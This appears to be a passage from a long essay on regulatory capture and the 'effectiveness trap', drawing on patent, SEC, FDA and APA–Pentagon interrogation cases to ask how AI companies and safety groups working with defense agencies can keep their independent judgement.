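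Some people on the insider side doubt that a mass movement would help. The writer Anton Leicht argues, according to Transformer, that it would adopt crude or unworkable proposals and that officials would associate serious organizations with "perceived crackpot protesters". When OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices in 2025 over an alleged threat by an activist, two protest groups quickly condemned violence. Condemning it was sensible, given the evidence on radical flanks, because the public may not distinguish between AI protest groups. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most advanced AI, thinks trusting the industry is the greater danger. He says the climate movement learned this from oil companies' lies about fossil fuels.

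Neither side can easily prove that its work caused a result. CeSIA can point to the questions AI companies are now asked under an international reporting system. Charbel says CeSIA made sure they covered whistleblower protection and the level at which a model's risks become unreasonable. Anyone can check that the questions are there, but not whether someone else would have proposed them. ControlAI can count briefings and signatures, but these mostly measure access. Charbel thinks the news about Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic alarmed people more than any open letter has so far. After the dispute, members of Congress proposed several bills. Advocates on either side could claim that their earlier work contributed to the alarm and the bills.

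Researchers with far better records have the same trouble. Kolb's *Protest and Opportunities* describes two studies of whether civil rights protests helped bring about laws against job discrimination. One counted the members of Congress who sponsored the bills and found no effect, while the other measured how comprehensive the bills were and found a strong effect. Scholars also prefer to study movements that won, which makes those movements' tactics look more effective than they were.

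Asking officials may not settle whether anyone influenced them, because they rarely admit to being pressured. When the historian Melvin Small interviewed former officials about the Vietnam War protests, he asked what about the protests had caught their attention rather than whether the protests had changed their decisions. An independent interviewer could ask officials about AI advisers in the same way, without telling them which organization wanted to know. Advisers could also write down before a meeting what they expect the official to do without them, and give the note to a funder to open a year later. That would not prove influence, but it would provide some of the correction that the French commenter found missing from private work.

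## How money, careers and company bend judgement

An AI company or researcher hoping to change a defense agency from the inside has to keep their own aims while working with it. Nobody has measured how often people in AI manage this, but researchers have studied officials who later worked for the firms they had dealt with, experts with ties to drug companies, and charities that took corporate money.

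An institution can influence people materially, through pay, grants or the hope of a job. It can also influence them through information, if they depend on it for facts, and through culture, by way of the shared identity, status and relationships that the law professor James Kwak describes. Researchers know most about material influence, mainly because payments and job changes leave records.

### Future employers

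The best evidence that the hope of a job can bend an official's decisions comes from patents. US patent examiners decide which inventions deserve protection, and many later join law firms that file applications for inventors. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) linked just over a million applications from 2001 to 2015 to the examiners who handled them and to the firms that later hired some of those examiners.

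Patent examiners granted 12.6 to 17.6 percent more patents to firms that later hired them. The lower figure, about 8.5 percentage points when the average grant rate was 63 percent, comes from the strictest comparison, which accounts for how generous each examiner was and how often each firm succeeded with other examiners. Examiners could not easily have picked out good applications from firms they liked, because the patent office assigns applications more or less at random within each technical specialty. The patents they granted to future employers also received 21 to 27 percent fewer citations from later patents, which suggests they were worse.

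Patent examiners might approve a firm's applications and later work there because they admire it. Tabakovic and Wollmann tested this explanation in several ways. Examiners were also more lenient, by about 5 points, toward other firms in the same postal area as their future employer, as one would expect if they did not yet know which local firm would have an opening. The effect was stronger in years when firms were hiring many examiners. Examiners who later left for a firm also favored firms near their old university. Examiners who stayed at the patent office did not, though they should have if affection for a familiar city were the cause.

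The hope of a job therefore explains the pattern better than admiration does. Tabakovic and Wollmann stress that this doesn't imply explicit deals, because an unspoken understanding would produce the same numbers. They also don't recommend banning such moves, since a ban might keep talented people from joining the patent office.

The hope of a job at a private law firm may have made lawyers tougher at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014, *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*) followed 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. About 31 percent of them left for private law firms. The researchers compared those who left with the other lawyers on the damages they won, whether criminal proceedings accompanied the case, and whether they charged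 the company's chief executive.

In cases with damages, the lawyers who later joined law firms won more money, and they did about as well as their colleagues on the other two measures. The differences were clearest among lawyers who went to firms that often defend clients against the SEC. When a firm's specialization in this work rose from the middle of the range to the top quarter, damages were 28 percent higher, and criminal proceedings and charges against the chief executive were each about 7 percent more likely. These firms want people who know how the SEC pursues cases, and a government lawyer can demonstrate that knowledge by winning them.

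The study also found some signs of favoritism. Among the lawyers who joined specialist firms, enforcement was weaker on some measures when they worked in Washington, close to senior officials, or when their new firm already employed many former SEC staff. Such firms may have been paying for connections.

The study's largest gap is that it covers only cases the SEC had already filed, so it misses the biggest favor an official can do a future employer, which is to bring no case. Michael Smallberg of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told The New York Times that his group had found contacts between current and former SEC employees long before the litigation stage. In *Revolving Elites*, Cox and Thomas (2019) say the research is inconclusive on whether these job moves have weakened the SEC.

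The patent and SEC findings conflict less than they seem to. Tabakovic and Wollmann could see whether an examiner favored one particular firm, while deHaan and colleagues mostly asked whether lawyers who would later leave were softer on everyone. The employers also wanted different things. A patent law firm gains from every patent it obtains, but little from an examiner's reputation for strictness. Finally, SEC lawyers work in court, where future employers can watch, whereas supervisors at the patent office mostly approve junior examiners' decisions without much checking.

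When a company hires a former regulator, it is hard to tell from outside whether it wants expertise or connections. According to *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*, companies appointed 10 to 29 percent more former regulators after the rules that applied to them became considerably stricter. They may have wanted people who understood the new rules or could call old colleagues.

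Someone who works on AI safety in a defense agency can ask what their likely next employer would pay for. They have a reason to become a demanding tester if they expect to join a company that tests AI systems, but a reason to be lenient if they expect to join a contractor with a product awaiting approval.

### Advisers with one paying friend

Outside experts have less at stake than employees, but ties to a company may still affect their votes. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of these experts to vote on questions about new drugs. *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) analyzed 15,739 votes by 1,379 committee members from 1997 to 2011, comparing members with and without financial ties.

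Members whose only ties were to the company behind the drug had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favor compared with members who had no ties. If a member without ties had a 50 percent chance of voting in favor, a member with these ties would have a 60 percent chance. Members who sat on an advisory board for that company alone had about five times the odds, which would raise the chance from 50 percent to 83 percent. Members with ties to both the company and its competitors did not vote detectably differently from members with no ties.

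An expert who works for several rivals gains less from the success of any one of them, so money could explain why only exclusive ties mattered. Money explains the finding about advisory boards less well. Experts on a company's advisory board also get to know its staff, who treat them as valued experts, and this may influence them as much as the fee does. Or companies may invite experts who already like their drugs. It is hard to separate these explanations by comparing experts who have ties with experts who don't.

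Other researchers have not consistently found a bias. The Milbank Quarterly's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2014) notes that two earlier studies, one commissioned by the FDA, found no significant relationship between financial ties and votes. Cooper and Golec (2019), in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, found a weak link between ties and votes for approval when they used the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict. With a broader definition, members with conflicts were less likely to vote for approval. They found stronger evidence that votes depend on members' characteristics, such as expertise.

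A review of 18 studies, *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* (2026), also describes the evidence on members' votes as mixed. It found a much stronger pattern among members of the public who speak at the meetings. Speakers with financial ties had three to six times the odds of giving favorable testimony. Some of that difference is probably due to who chooses to speak, since a patient who benefited from a drug has reason to praise it anyway.

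The finding about exclusive ties therefore needs more support, but it suggests an easy precaution. A researcher whose only outside work is advising one defense agency could also advise a legislature or a group that disagrees with the agency.

### Gifts that come before opinions

Organizations that take money from a company tend to support it in public soon afterwards. US agencies usually have to invite comments on a proposed regulation before they make it final, and both companies and nonprofits send them. In *Hall of Mirrors*, Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2021) combined the comments from 2003 to 2016 with tax records of gifts from the foundations of large American companies, for a sample of 892 companies and 11,002 nonprofits.

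In the year after a company gave to a nonprofit, the two were 76 percent more likely to comment on the same regulation. Bertrand and colleagues compared each pair with itself in other years, so a lasting shared interest can't explain the increase. The two comments were also more similar after a gift. When a recent recipient had commented, the agency's published discussion of the final regulation was closer to the company's own comment by 16 percent of a standard deviation, a modest effect. The researchers could not compare comments with the legal text itself, so this is better evidence that the agency paid attention to the company's views than that it changed the rule.

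The gifts may have bought opinions, or they may have helped organizations express opinions they already held. Bertrand and colleagues point out that the second explanation requires companies to find nonprofits that happen to agree with them at exactly the right moment. Even if they do, an agency that doesn't know about the gift will overestimate the company's independent support.

At least one recipient has admitted that it had to support a donor's side to get money. In 2014 the utility Florida Power and Light wanted the state to weaken its energy-efficiency goals. The Florida conference of the NAACP, the civil rights organization, had received $225,000 from the utility and filed comments that copied the utility's lobbying materials word for word. The state commission cited those comments when it cut the goals by 90 percent. The conference's director later said it had been clear that "if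 we wanted the money, we had to" support the utilities. In Missouri the coal company Peabody stopped giving to a local NAACP branch that had criticized coal to federal regulators, and told the branch's president, "We only give money to our friends".

Such cases came to light through leaks and journalism, so they are probably worse than average. An earlier study, *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2020), estimated that only 6.3 percent of corporate charitable giving may be politically motivated. *Hall of Mirrors* also found barely significant evidence that gifts had less effect on whether research and policy organizations commented.

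The Dutch COC had written down its demands before any ministry paid it to work on them. The Florida conference apparently had not done the same on energy policy. A safety organization that plans to take money from an AI company or a defense agency could likewise publish its views first, so that outsiders can later see whether those views changed.

Fisman, in a blog post also called *Hall of Mirrors*, recommends that regulators at least know about financial ties between the groups that comment. He thinks a ban would be impractical because intent is hard to prove. Disclosure would help a defense official who hears the same advice from an AI company and a university laboratory that the company funds. It would do less to stop the laboratory from adjusting its views to please the company.

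### Depending on the other side for facts

People can lose their independence without taking money if the other side supplies most of what they know. Kwak cites the legal scholar Wendy Wagner, who argues that interest groups exploit agencies' duty to consider everything they receive by sending them huge amounts of complex material. Another legal scholar, Nicholas Bagley, adds that an agency acting in good faith may lack the means to check what a company tells it.

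The SEC made itself dependent in this way in 2004, when it let the largest investment banks use their own models to calculate their capital, the cushion that protects a bank against losses. This effectively allowed the banks to borrow more in the years before the financial crisis. In return, the SEC received new powers to supervise the banks, but it hardly used them.

An agency with other sources of information does not always listen to them. In 2003 the federal regulator of national banks received more than 2,700 letters about two proposals to free those banks from state laws. The great majority of the individually written letters opposed the proposals, but the regulator changed only minor points. A lack of contrary information does not explain that choice, which may have come from an honest belief in deregulation.

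An AI company and a defense agency can depend on each other for information. The agency relies on the company to explain how a model works and when it fails, while the company relies on the agency to find out what happens when soldiers use the model, because most of that is secret. If the agency mainly passes on success stories, the company may sincerely conclude that its earlier worries were exaggerated. JASON's physicists depended on Pentagon briefings in the same way.

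A company that works with an agency could ask for a contractual right to see reports of failures, and for testing by security-cleared experts who work for neither side. If the agency refuses both, the company should trust its own staff less when they say how well the work is going.

### Identity, status and relationships

In *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016), Kwak admits that cultural influence is much harder to document, and says nobody has data on how many regulators' children go to school with lobbyists' children.

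Kwak's best example comes from the SEC's investigation of Goldman Sachs over ABACUS, a mortgage investment that the bank had sold before the crisis. James Kidney, a veteran SEC lawyer, wanted to pursue senior executives. Reid Muoio, who led the team, disagreed, and wrote in an email of "good people who have done one bad thing". Kwak takes this as sympathy for people whom SEC lawyers saw as like themselves. Kidney had warned his colleagues against adopting the bankers' thinking and joining "the Wall Street Elders". Kwak thinks these colleagues wanted to feel that they belonged to a sophisticated club, whether or not they wanted jobs on Wall Street.

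The email shows that sympathy for the defendants entered the discussion, which researchers can rarely establish, but it can't show what decided the case. Kwak concedes that the SEC might have lost the broader case Kidney wanted to bring, and a lawyer who expects to lose may also say something kind about the defendants.

Adair Turner, who chaired Britain's financial regulator, said supervisors tended to work with a bank to solve problems instead of enforcing the rules. The economist Joseph Stiglitz thought regulators who spent their time with bankers came to believe that what was good for Wall Street was good for America.

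The SEC study is a rough test of whether former colleagues shape an official's judgement. In a small sample of 195 pairings of lawyers with cases, deHaan and colleagues found no systematic difference between SEC lawyers who had come from private law firms and those who had not. If old loyalties had a strong effect, those from private firms should have been more lenient. But the result may not apply to officials who came from banks, and the sample might have been too small to show a moderate effect.

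A company's engineer who attends a defense agency's briefings about a foreign enemy may start to say "we" when talking about the agency. Generals have high status, and a security clearance gives the engineer some too. The clearance also offers an easy reason to dismiss critics, who haven't seen the secret evidence. Relationships may be the hardest influence to resist. An officer whose unit is in danger may ask for a feature that the company's rules forbid, and the engineer will have to refuse someone they know and like.

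None of these people would be acting corruptly, and sometimes the officer would be right. The engineer can best use Kwak's categories as a reason to discuss such requests with someone who has never met the officer.

### Did military money redirect American physics?

Money can also change which questions people work on without changing their opinions. The historians of science Paul Forman and Daniel Kevles disagreed about whether this happened to American physicists after the Second World War.

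In *Behind Quantum Electronics* (1987), Forman argued that military money drew physicists toward techniques and devices with military uses. The armed services paid for much of the physics done in universities, and usually let the physicists publish. The physicists believed they were using the military to fund research that interested them, but Forman thought the military was largely using them. His main example was the field that produced the maser, a device that amplifies microwaves, and later the laser. Charles Townes, who led the team that built the first maser, had the idea in 1951 while he was in Washington for a Navy committee on very short radio waves.

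Kevles replied in *Cold War and Hot Physics* (1990) that Forman's argument assumes the money led people away from some truer physics. For Kevles, physics is what physicists do. They had helped create the system of military support, and they used it to study subjects such as elementary particles, which had little obvious use in war.

Forman's claim relies on a comparison with American physics as it would have been without military money, which nobody can observe. But Kevles's reply makes redirection almost impossible to detect, because whatever the physicists ended up doing would count as their own choice. The maser fits both historians' accounts, because the Navy had good reason to want it, and astronomers and clockmakers later found it extremely useful.

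Whether an organization has drifted is easier to settle if it wrote down its research plans before the money arrived. Suppose an AI company planned to have forty people studying how models deceive their users, but three years after its first defense contract it has ten people on that and sixty making models work on classified networks. Even if its beliefs about deception were unchanged and each staff transfer made sense, the company would have drifted unless it could show that it had learned something that made the original plan less important.

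### How AI companies influence policy

Most research on capture in AI concerns companies' influence over government. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and three colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how the industry gets the rules it wants. The experts worried mostly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favors some goals too heavily.

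Agenda-setting, which means influencing what issues officials think about, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. Advocacy such as lobbying came up in 13, influence over academics in 10, management of information in 9, and cultural capture through status in 7. These experts therefore thought that companies achieve a lot before anyone negotiates over a particular rule.

The numbers measure how often experts mentioned a channel, which doesn't tell us how much it changed policy. Experts may also mention agenda-setting often because it is broad enough to fit many stories. By Carpenter and Moss's standard for proving regulatory capture, interviews like these can suggest where to look, but they don't prove that any particular policy served companies at the public's expense.

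The findings also complicate the case for engagement. If a safety-focused company gets officials to worry about the same risks it does, the company would call this influence, while an expert in the study might call it agenda-setting by industry. Which description is fairer depends on whether those risks are also the ones that matter most to the public.

### Who decides what counts as safe

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, think companies and safety organizations have already done harm by setting the agenda. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), they argue that AI developers have redefined "safety" in a way that speeds up military adoption.

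Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of risk analysis who had worked on the atomic bomb, held that experts should measure a risk and society should decide how much of it to accept. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, similar to the ordinary risks of daily life. Once a limit was agreed, engineers could test a design against it. Starr thought experts who set the limit themselves had taken over a decision that belongs to the public in a democracy.

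No legislature has set such a limit for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and safety organizations have used their own judgement instead, and have justified lower standards by pointing to a race with China and to speculative threats to human existence. They also accuse these groups of borrowing engineering terms without keeping their meaning. In engineering, a safety case is a documented argument that a system is safe enough for a specified use. A general-purpose AI model has no single specified use, so a document with the same name may provide much less assurance. An official who assumes the engineering meaning could approve a system that would fail the engineering test. Khlaaf and Myers West think lower standards would also weaken the military, since enemies could exploit systems that nobody had properly checked.

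The best reply is that the argument lumps together people who want very different things. Some who worry about threats to human existence want to stop the development of advanced AI, so they are hardly speeding up its military use. Anthropic objects to fully autonomous weapons mainly because it considers current models too unreliable, which is close to Khlaaf and Myers West's own view. The Pentagon also adopted AI before this vocabulary was common in Washington, so it may not have needed a new definition of safety to send Maven's first algorithms to Somalia.

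Developers can also say that they needed new methods. Traditional safety engineering works best when engineers can list the ways a system might fail, and nobody can do this fully for a language model. Khlaaf and Myers West would probably answer that such a system is not ready for use in war. They have the stronger position on this point, because the lack of a suitable test is a poor reason to accept a weaker one.

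Their account of the cause is less convincing than their warning about standards. They describe changed definitions and a motive for changing them, but not a case in which an agency approved a system because the new language misled it. But their argument fits Kwak's account of identity. A company that describes itself as helping democracies win a race puts itself on the same team as its military customer, and may find it harder to say the customer should wait.

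### What applies to a rich company and a defense ministry

The patent study applies poorly to the staff of a wealthy AI company. An examiner could raise their salary from about $100,000 to as much as $160,000 by moving to a law firm, whereas an AI engineer who joins a defense ministry usually takes a large pay cut. The officials who buy and test the company's models are more like the examiner, because they may hope to work for the company one day. If that hope makes them lenient, the company may get terms it likes and conclude that its arguments persuaded them.

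The SEC study suggests that such officials might instead be strict, to show future employers their skill. That seems less likely when the work is secret, because those employers can't see it, but they would still notice whether an official had been pleasant to deal with.

The donation study applies mainly to the organizations around the company, because a small charity may close if it loses a donor, while a rich AI company can survive losing one contract. But a company that seeks independent reviews of its defense work will often turn to nonprofits and university researchers, some of whom may depend on money from the company or the ministry. Their approval is worth less if they had reason to fear the consequences of disapproving.

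A company's wealth only partly protects its judgement about a contract, because the people who make daily decisions about the contract may have more at stake than the company does. A large AI company has millions of other customers, so it resembles the drug advisers who worked for several rivals, but its defense sales team may have only one customer. The team's bonuses, promotions and friendships could depend on keeping that customer happy, even if the contract hardly matters to the company's finances. The company could have someone outside the team decide whether to relax a rule, and pay the team the same whether or not it wins the sale.

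Dependence on the other side for facts probably matters more with a defense ministry than with any of the agencies in these studies. Patents and comments on regulations are public, so researchers could check the officials' work years later, but a company may never learn which strikes its model contributed to. Cultural influence also seems likely to carry over, since engineers can admire generals however much revenue their company has, but the evidence for it is the weakest of all.

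## Staying silent in order to stay useful

An insider who has kept their own aims still has to decide when to speak up for them. Objecting annoys colleagues, and the insider may lose the access that made the job worth taking. It can therefore be sensible to hold back an objection to keep some influence for later, but some people keep holding back for their whole careers.

### The effectiveness trap

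James C. Thomson worked on East Asia policy at the State Department and the White House from 1961 to 1966, while a limited American involvement in Vietnam grew into a major war. After leaving, he wrote *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (Thomson, 1968) to explain how able and decent officials had produced a policy he thought disastrous. He lists many causes, including exhaustion and wishful thinking. Two others concern officials who doubted the war but stayed in their jobs.

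Officials prized what they called their "effectiveness", a mixture of training, style and connections that made others listen to them. The worst thing anyone could whisper about a colleague was that he was beginning to lose his effectiveness. Officials therefore gave way on the current issue to stay effective on later ones, which Thomson called the effectiveness trap. The trap also discouraged them from resigning in protest, because anyone who left would lose even a small chance of preventing something bad. Rich and famous men near the end of their careers kept quiet too, so fear of losing a livelihood can't be the whole explanation.

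The reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. My colleagues listen to me now, and they will listen less if I object.
2. This decision will probably go ahead whatever I say.
3. A more important decision is coming, and I may be able to change that one.
4. So I should stay quiet for now.

The first three steps are often true, but they are usually just as true at the next decision, so the same reasoning leads to silence again.

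An example with invented numbers shows the mistake. Suppose an official always has about ten bad decisions ahead. An objection has a 10 percent chance of stopping any one of them, but each objection halves the chance that later ones will work. The official expects to stop one decision on average with ten future objections. Objecting today would stop 0.1 decisions on average and seems to give up half of that future influence, or 0.5, so the official stays quiet. The next year, the official makes the same calculation and stays quiet again. Over ten years, objecting every time would have stopped only about 0.2 decisions on average (0.1 + 0.05 + 0.025 and so on), but staying quiet stopped none, because the official never used the influence they were saving.

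Waiting also tends to make an objection less likely to succeed. Thomson observed that people who take part in a decision acquire a stake in it, and that changing their minds later means rejecting a chain of their earlier choices. Silence can also mislead the person in charge. In the summer of 1964, President Johnson asked for a wide range of options on Vietnam. His advisers settled on bombing the North and presented it alongside two alternatives that nobody could take seriously, so he saw only agreement. Thomson thinks Johnson could have used his election victory that autumn to reduce the American commitment, though nobody can know whether he would have.

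### Dissenters with a fixed role

Speaking up does not always get an insider out of the trap. When George Ball, the undersecretary of state, argued against escalating the war, his colleagues made him the official devil's advocate. They invited him to speak from time to time, and then escalated. In Thomson's account everyone felt better afterwards, Ball because he had fought for what was right and the others because they had listened to the opposing case. Johnson is said to have greeted another doubter, his aide Bill Moyers, with "Well, here comes Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Thomson's own boss called him "my favorite dove", and Thomson admits he enjoyed it.

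The government also used its doubters to calm its critics. One of Thomson's colleagues, who had dealt with Indochina since 1954 and had serious doubts about the war, spent three quarters of his working days on public relations. He drafted replies to important critics and met delegations of Quakers, clergymen and academics so that the decision-makers did not have to. Thomson had to prepare a White House pamphlet called *Why Vietnam*, and fought unsuccessfully to add a question mark to the title.

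Thomson wrote from memory about events he had taken part in, and he was partly guessing at what Ball felt. He also concedes that the war might have worsened faster if Ball had kept silent or left sooner. But his account suggests that if colleagues know in advance when a dissenter will object and what will happen afterwards, the objection probably no longer influences them.

### When an objection is worth saving

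Some silence is justified, because people stop listening to a colleague who objects to everything, and some decisions matter far more than others. In the invented example, suppose the official knows that one coming decision is ten times as bad as any other. Objecting to it at full strength is worth 1.0. Objecting to something minor first would gain 0.1 but reduce the value of the later objection to 0.5. Waiting is right in this case, provided the official objects when the time comes.

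Someone saving an objection should be able to name the decision they are saving it for. They can write down that decision and the date they expect it by, and show this to someone outside the institution. If the date arrives and they find a new reason to wait, they are probably in the trap of postponing the objection indefinitely. They can also raise smaller doubts in private at little risk, and go outside the institution if that fails, as Garwin did when he testified against the supersonic plane.

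### Psychologists and interrogation after 2001

The American Psychological Association's dealings with the Pentagon show the same reasoning across a whole profession. The association, which had more than 120,000 members in 2015, writes the profession's ethics code. The Pentagon was one of the largest employers of psychologists, and in the 1990s it had trained a few of them to prescribe psychiatric drugs, which helped the profession compete with psychiatrists.

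Much of what the public knows about the case comes from an investigation that the association paid for. Its board hired the law firm Sidley Austin in November 2014, after the journalist James Risen accused the association of helping the government. *Independent Review Relating to APA Ethics Guidelines, National Security Interrogations, and Torture* (Hoffman, Carter and colleagues, 2015) drew on more than 50,000 documents and interviews with 148 people. The investigators could not compel anyone to testify or read classified files, and several people they criticized reject their conclusions.

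After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the CIA and the Pentagon used "enhanced interrogation techniques" such as stress positions and sleep deprivation on prisoners, and the CIA also used waterboarding. Justice Department lawyers defined torture so narrowly that physical pain counted only if it resembled the pain of organ failure, loss of a bodily function or death. Military psychologists advised interrogators at the prison at Guantánamo Bay. In November 2004 the *New York Times* described a leaked Red Cross report alleging that psychologists there had been involved in coercion "tantamount to torture".

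Defenders of the psychologists' role argued that it protected prisoners. People with complete power over a captive tend to become harsher over time, which psychologists call behavioral drift. A trained observer might notice this and stop it. The military already used psychologists this way in courses where instructors play enemy captors and interrogate American soldiers.

Hoffman and colleagues found this argument "either naïve or intentionally disingenuous". The soldiers on those courses have consented, and nobody's safety depends on what they reveal. At Guantánamo the psychologist was also supposed to make the interrogation effective. To stop an interrogation, the psychologist would have to tell a colleague under great pressure to get results that he had gone too far, without a clear rule to point to. A less confident psychologist might not manage that. The association could have limited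 psychologists to monitoring safety, but it didn't. An AI company would create a similar conflict if the same engineers helped an agency get results from its model and watched for misuse.

### Three days in June 2005

The association set up a task force to decide whether psychologists could ethically take part in interrogations. The association's staff first proposed ten members, four of whom worked for the military or the Pentagon. Debra Dunivin, the lead psychologist supporting interrogations at Guantánamo, then wrote to the selection committee to suggest members. About 70 percent of the 111 nominees had no military or government job. The committee still chose six people from the military and the Pentagon, five of whom Dunivin had suggested. Only three of the nine voting members were independent of the Pentagon. Dunivin's husband, Russ Newman, a senior executive of the association, took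 part in the meeting, and the association did not disclose the conflict of interest.

The members met from June 24 to 26. Stephen Behnke, the association's ethics director, drafted the report as they talked. He had also written nearly all the emails the group's chair sent to members beforehand, as both later admitted. Toward the end of the first day, members had to stop taking notes.

Michael Wessells, a Columbia University professor who worked with children in war zones, wanted the task force to define its limits by the Geneva Conventions. The military members replied that they could not publicly oppose their government's position on the law. The next day Wessells asked the group to say which techniques were off limits. Behnke's draft would have stopped psychologists from advising on techniques that cause psychological distress, with a large exception for purposes such as preventing future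 violence. Several military members found even that too restrictive. Morgan Banks, a senior Army psychologist, wrote a replacement by hand. It told psychologists only to be "mindful" that a prisoner might have done nothing wrong and might know nothing useful.

Banks's sentence is the eighth of twelve statements in the American Psychological Association's *Report of the Presidential Task Force on Psychological Ethics and National Security* (2005). The first forbids psychologists to take part in torture or in cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment, and the second requires them to report it. A ban on torture gave prisoners little protection while the government was defining the word so narrowly. The report also says that psychologists may advise on interrogations and are "in a unique position" to help keep them safe and ethical. A psychologist who can't resolve a conflict between ethics and the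 law may follow the law. The task force did not judge what had already happened, because the board had not asked it to investigate.

The three civilians accepted the report anyway. Behnke had promised a casebook with specific examples within four to six months, which was crucial for Wessells. He and another civilian, Jean Maria Arrigo, gave way on the report because they expected to shape the casebook, which is the reasoning of the effectiveness trap. Arrigo and the third civilian, Nina Thomas, also felt intense pressure from the larger group. Behnke and other leaders later cited the three approvals as proof that the report did not simply reflect the Pentagon's position. The civilians admit that a firm refusal might have made a difference.

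The casebook never appeared. Almost six years later Behnke produced a 30-page draft and told colleagues that its main aim was to give answers "that would not cause us any problems".

The association's elected council, which normally sets policy, was due to meet about six weeks after the task force. Instead of waiting for it, the board declared an emergency and adopted the report by email within a week. The association's president, Ronald Levant, told the board that the emergency was bad press. The Pentagon was also in a hurry. A staff member wrote that the defense secretary's assistant would be waiting by the fax machine.

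### What the 2015 review concluded

Hoffman and colleagues concluded that association officials, mainly Behnke, had colluded with Pentagon officials to keep the association's ethics rules no stricter than the Pentagon's own. The association officials mainly wanted to please the Pentagon, but they also wanted good publicity and more opportunities for psychologists. The investigators found little sign that anyone had analyzed which position was ethically right.

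The investigators believed that officials had strong reasons to suspect abuse and deliberately avoided finding out more. They did not find that officials knew about the enhanced interrogation program or intended to support torture. They also rejected some of the critics' accusations. For example, the clause that let psychologists follow the law over their ethics code dates from October 2000, so nobody wrote it to help with the war on terror.

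The coordination continued for at least three years after the task force met. Behnke regularly asked Banks to approve the association's public statements before he issued them, and warned him that "discretion about prior review is essential". Behnke also taught ethics on the Army's training course for interrogation psychologists. The Pentagon paid for this, and he did not tell the board. When members of the council proposed to keep psychologists out of Guantánamo, he offered to help draft the text and then weakened it.

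In 2008 the association's members voted to bar psychologists from working in places that hold people in violation of international law or the US Constitution. Opponents got the word "unlawful" into the title of the implementing resolution. The Pentagon had just declared that Guantánamo complied with the Geneva Conventions, so Larry James, an Army psychologist on the council, reported that the resolution would change nothing.

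If this account is right, the officials had never wanted to restrain the Pentagon. The reformers who held back their objections for too long were the civilians on the task force. Behnke may still have believed in what he was doing. Military psychologists called him a hero and thanked him warmly, which is how cultural capture would work, but we can't tell from his emails whether friendship changed his views or only rewarded them.

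### The military psychologists' reply

*The Hoffman Report*, a web page of the association's military division, the Society for Military Psychology, collects the main objections. Banks, Dunivin, James and Newman called the review a "rhetoric-laden prosecutorial brief" that relied on guesswork. Their most specific complaint is that it left out "very restrictive" Pentagon guidelines that governed interrogations in Iraq, Afghanistan and Guantánamo when the task force met. If those guidelines already prevented abuse, ethics rules that matched them were not permissive. Banks told Vice News that he had been doing the opposite of enabling torture. Another psychologist, Richard Kilburg, argued that the investigators had assigned motives to people and misrepresented their interviews.

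The division's own task force also questioned whether the review, which had cost almost $5 million, was accurate and complete. In 2016 the association hired Hoffman again to consider these criticisms and the Pentagon policies. Former chairs of its ethics committee objected that he had a conflict of interest. According to the Society for Military Psychology, the division's leaders were still asking the board for a substantive answer in April 2019.

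The emails show that the coordination happened, so the complaint about the guidelines affects only how much harm it could have done. If the Pentagon's rules were so strict, its psychologists had little reason to resist putting the same limits into an ethics code. Banks told Hoffman and colleagues that some stress positions, such as holding a push-up, might be acceptable, which suggests that the rules allowed some discretion.

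The review's conclusions about motive are easier to doubt. People who sincerely believed that psychologists made interrogations safer, and that critics would drive the psychologists out, could have written many of the emails. But even they would have had no good reason to hide the coordination from their own board.

### What the psychiatrists' refusal achieved

Psychiatrists faced the same choice and refused. In October 2005 the presidents of the two associations toured Guantánamo together. Steven Sharfstein, the psychiatrists' president, recalls in the Group for the Advancement of Psychiatry's *Medicine and Torture* that the visitors then spent a long evening at an officers' club debating whether to take part in interrogations. According to Psychiatric News, Levant told the officials that psychologists could take part as long as there was no torture, while Sharfstein thought any participation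 by physicians was ethically problematic.

The American Psychiatric Association's assembly voted in May 2006, after a long and impassioned debate, to ban psychiatrists from being in the interrogation room, suggesting questions or advising on techniques (Psychiatric News, *Assembly, Board Pass Statement On Detainee Interrogations*, 2006). The association kept the policy in its *Position Statement on Psychiatric Participation in Interrogation of Detainees* (2019). The American Medical Association also tells physicians not to conduct interrogations or take part in them directly, though they may examine prisoners to treat them.

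The psychiatrists' ban did not remove behavioral advisers from interrogations. In June 2006 the Pentagon issued a policy that made psychologists its first choice and allowed psychiatrists only when no qualified psychologist was available. The official responsible said the psychologists' "clear support" had influenced the decision. Physicians for Human Rights protested that Pentagon guidelines still involved psychiatrists and psychologists in individual interrogations.

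The psychiatrists were easy to replace partly because the psychologists had already agreed, so this is weaker evidence than it looks for the argument that someone else will do the work. Hoffman and colleagues think that a stricter position from the psychologists, especially alongside the other professions, might have pressured the government to change its own. But the association has no power over non-members, so the Pentagon might instead have relied on psychologists who didn't belong to it, such as Banks.

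Nobody has shown that either choice helped detainees. Military psychologists assured the association that their presence had stopped earlier abuses. That may be true in some cases, but Hoffman and colleagues found that the association had not checked, and most of the records that could settle the question are secret. The psychiatrists can say only that they told their members not to help with interrogations.

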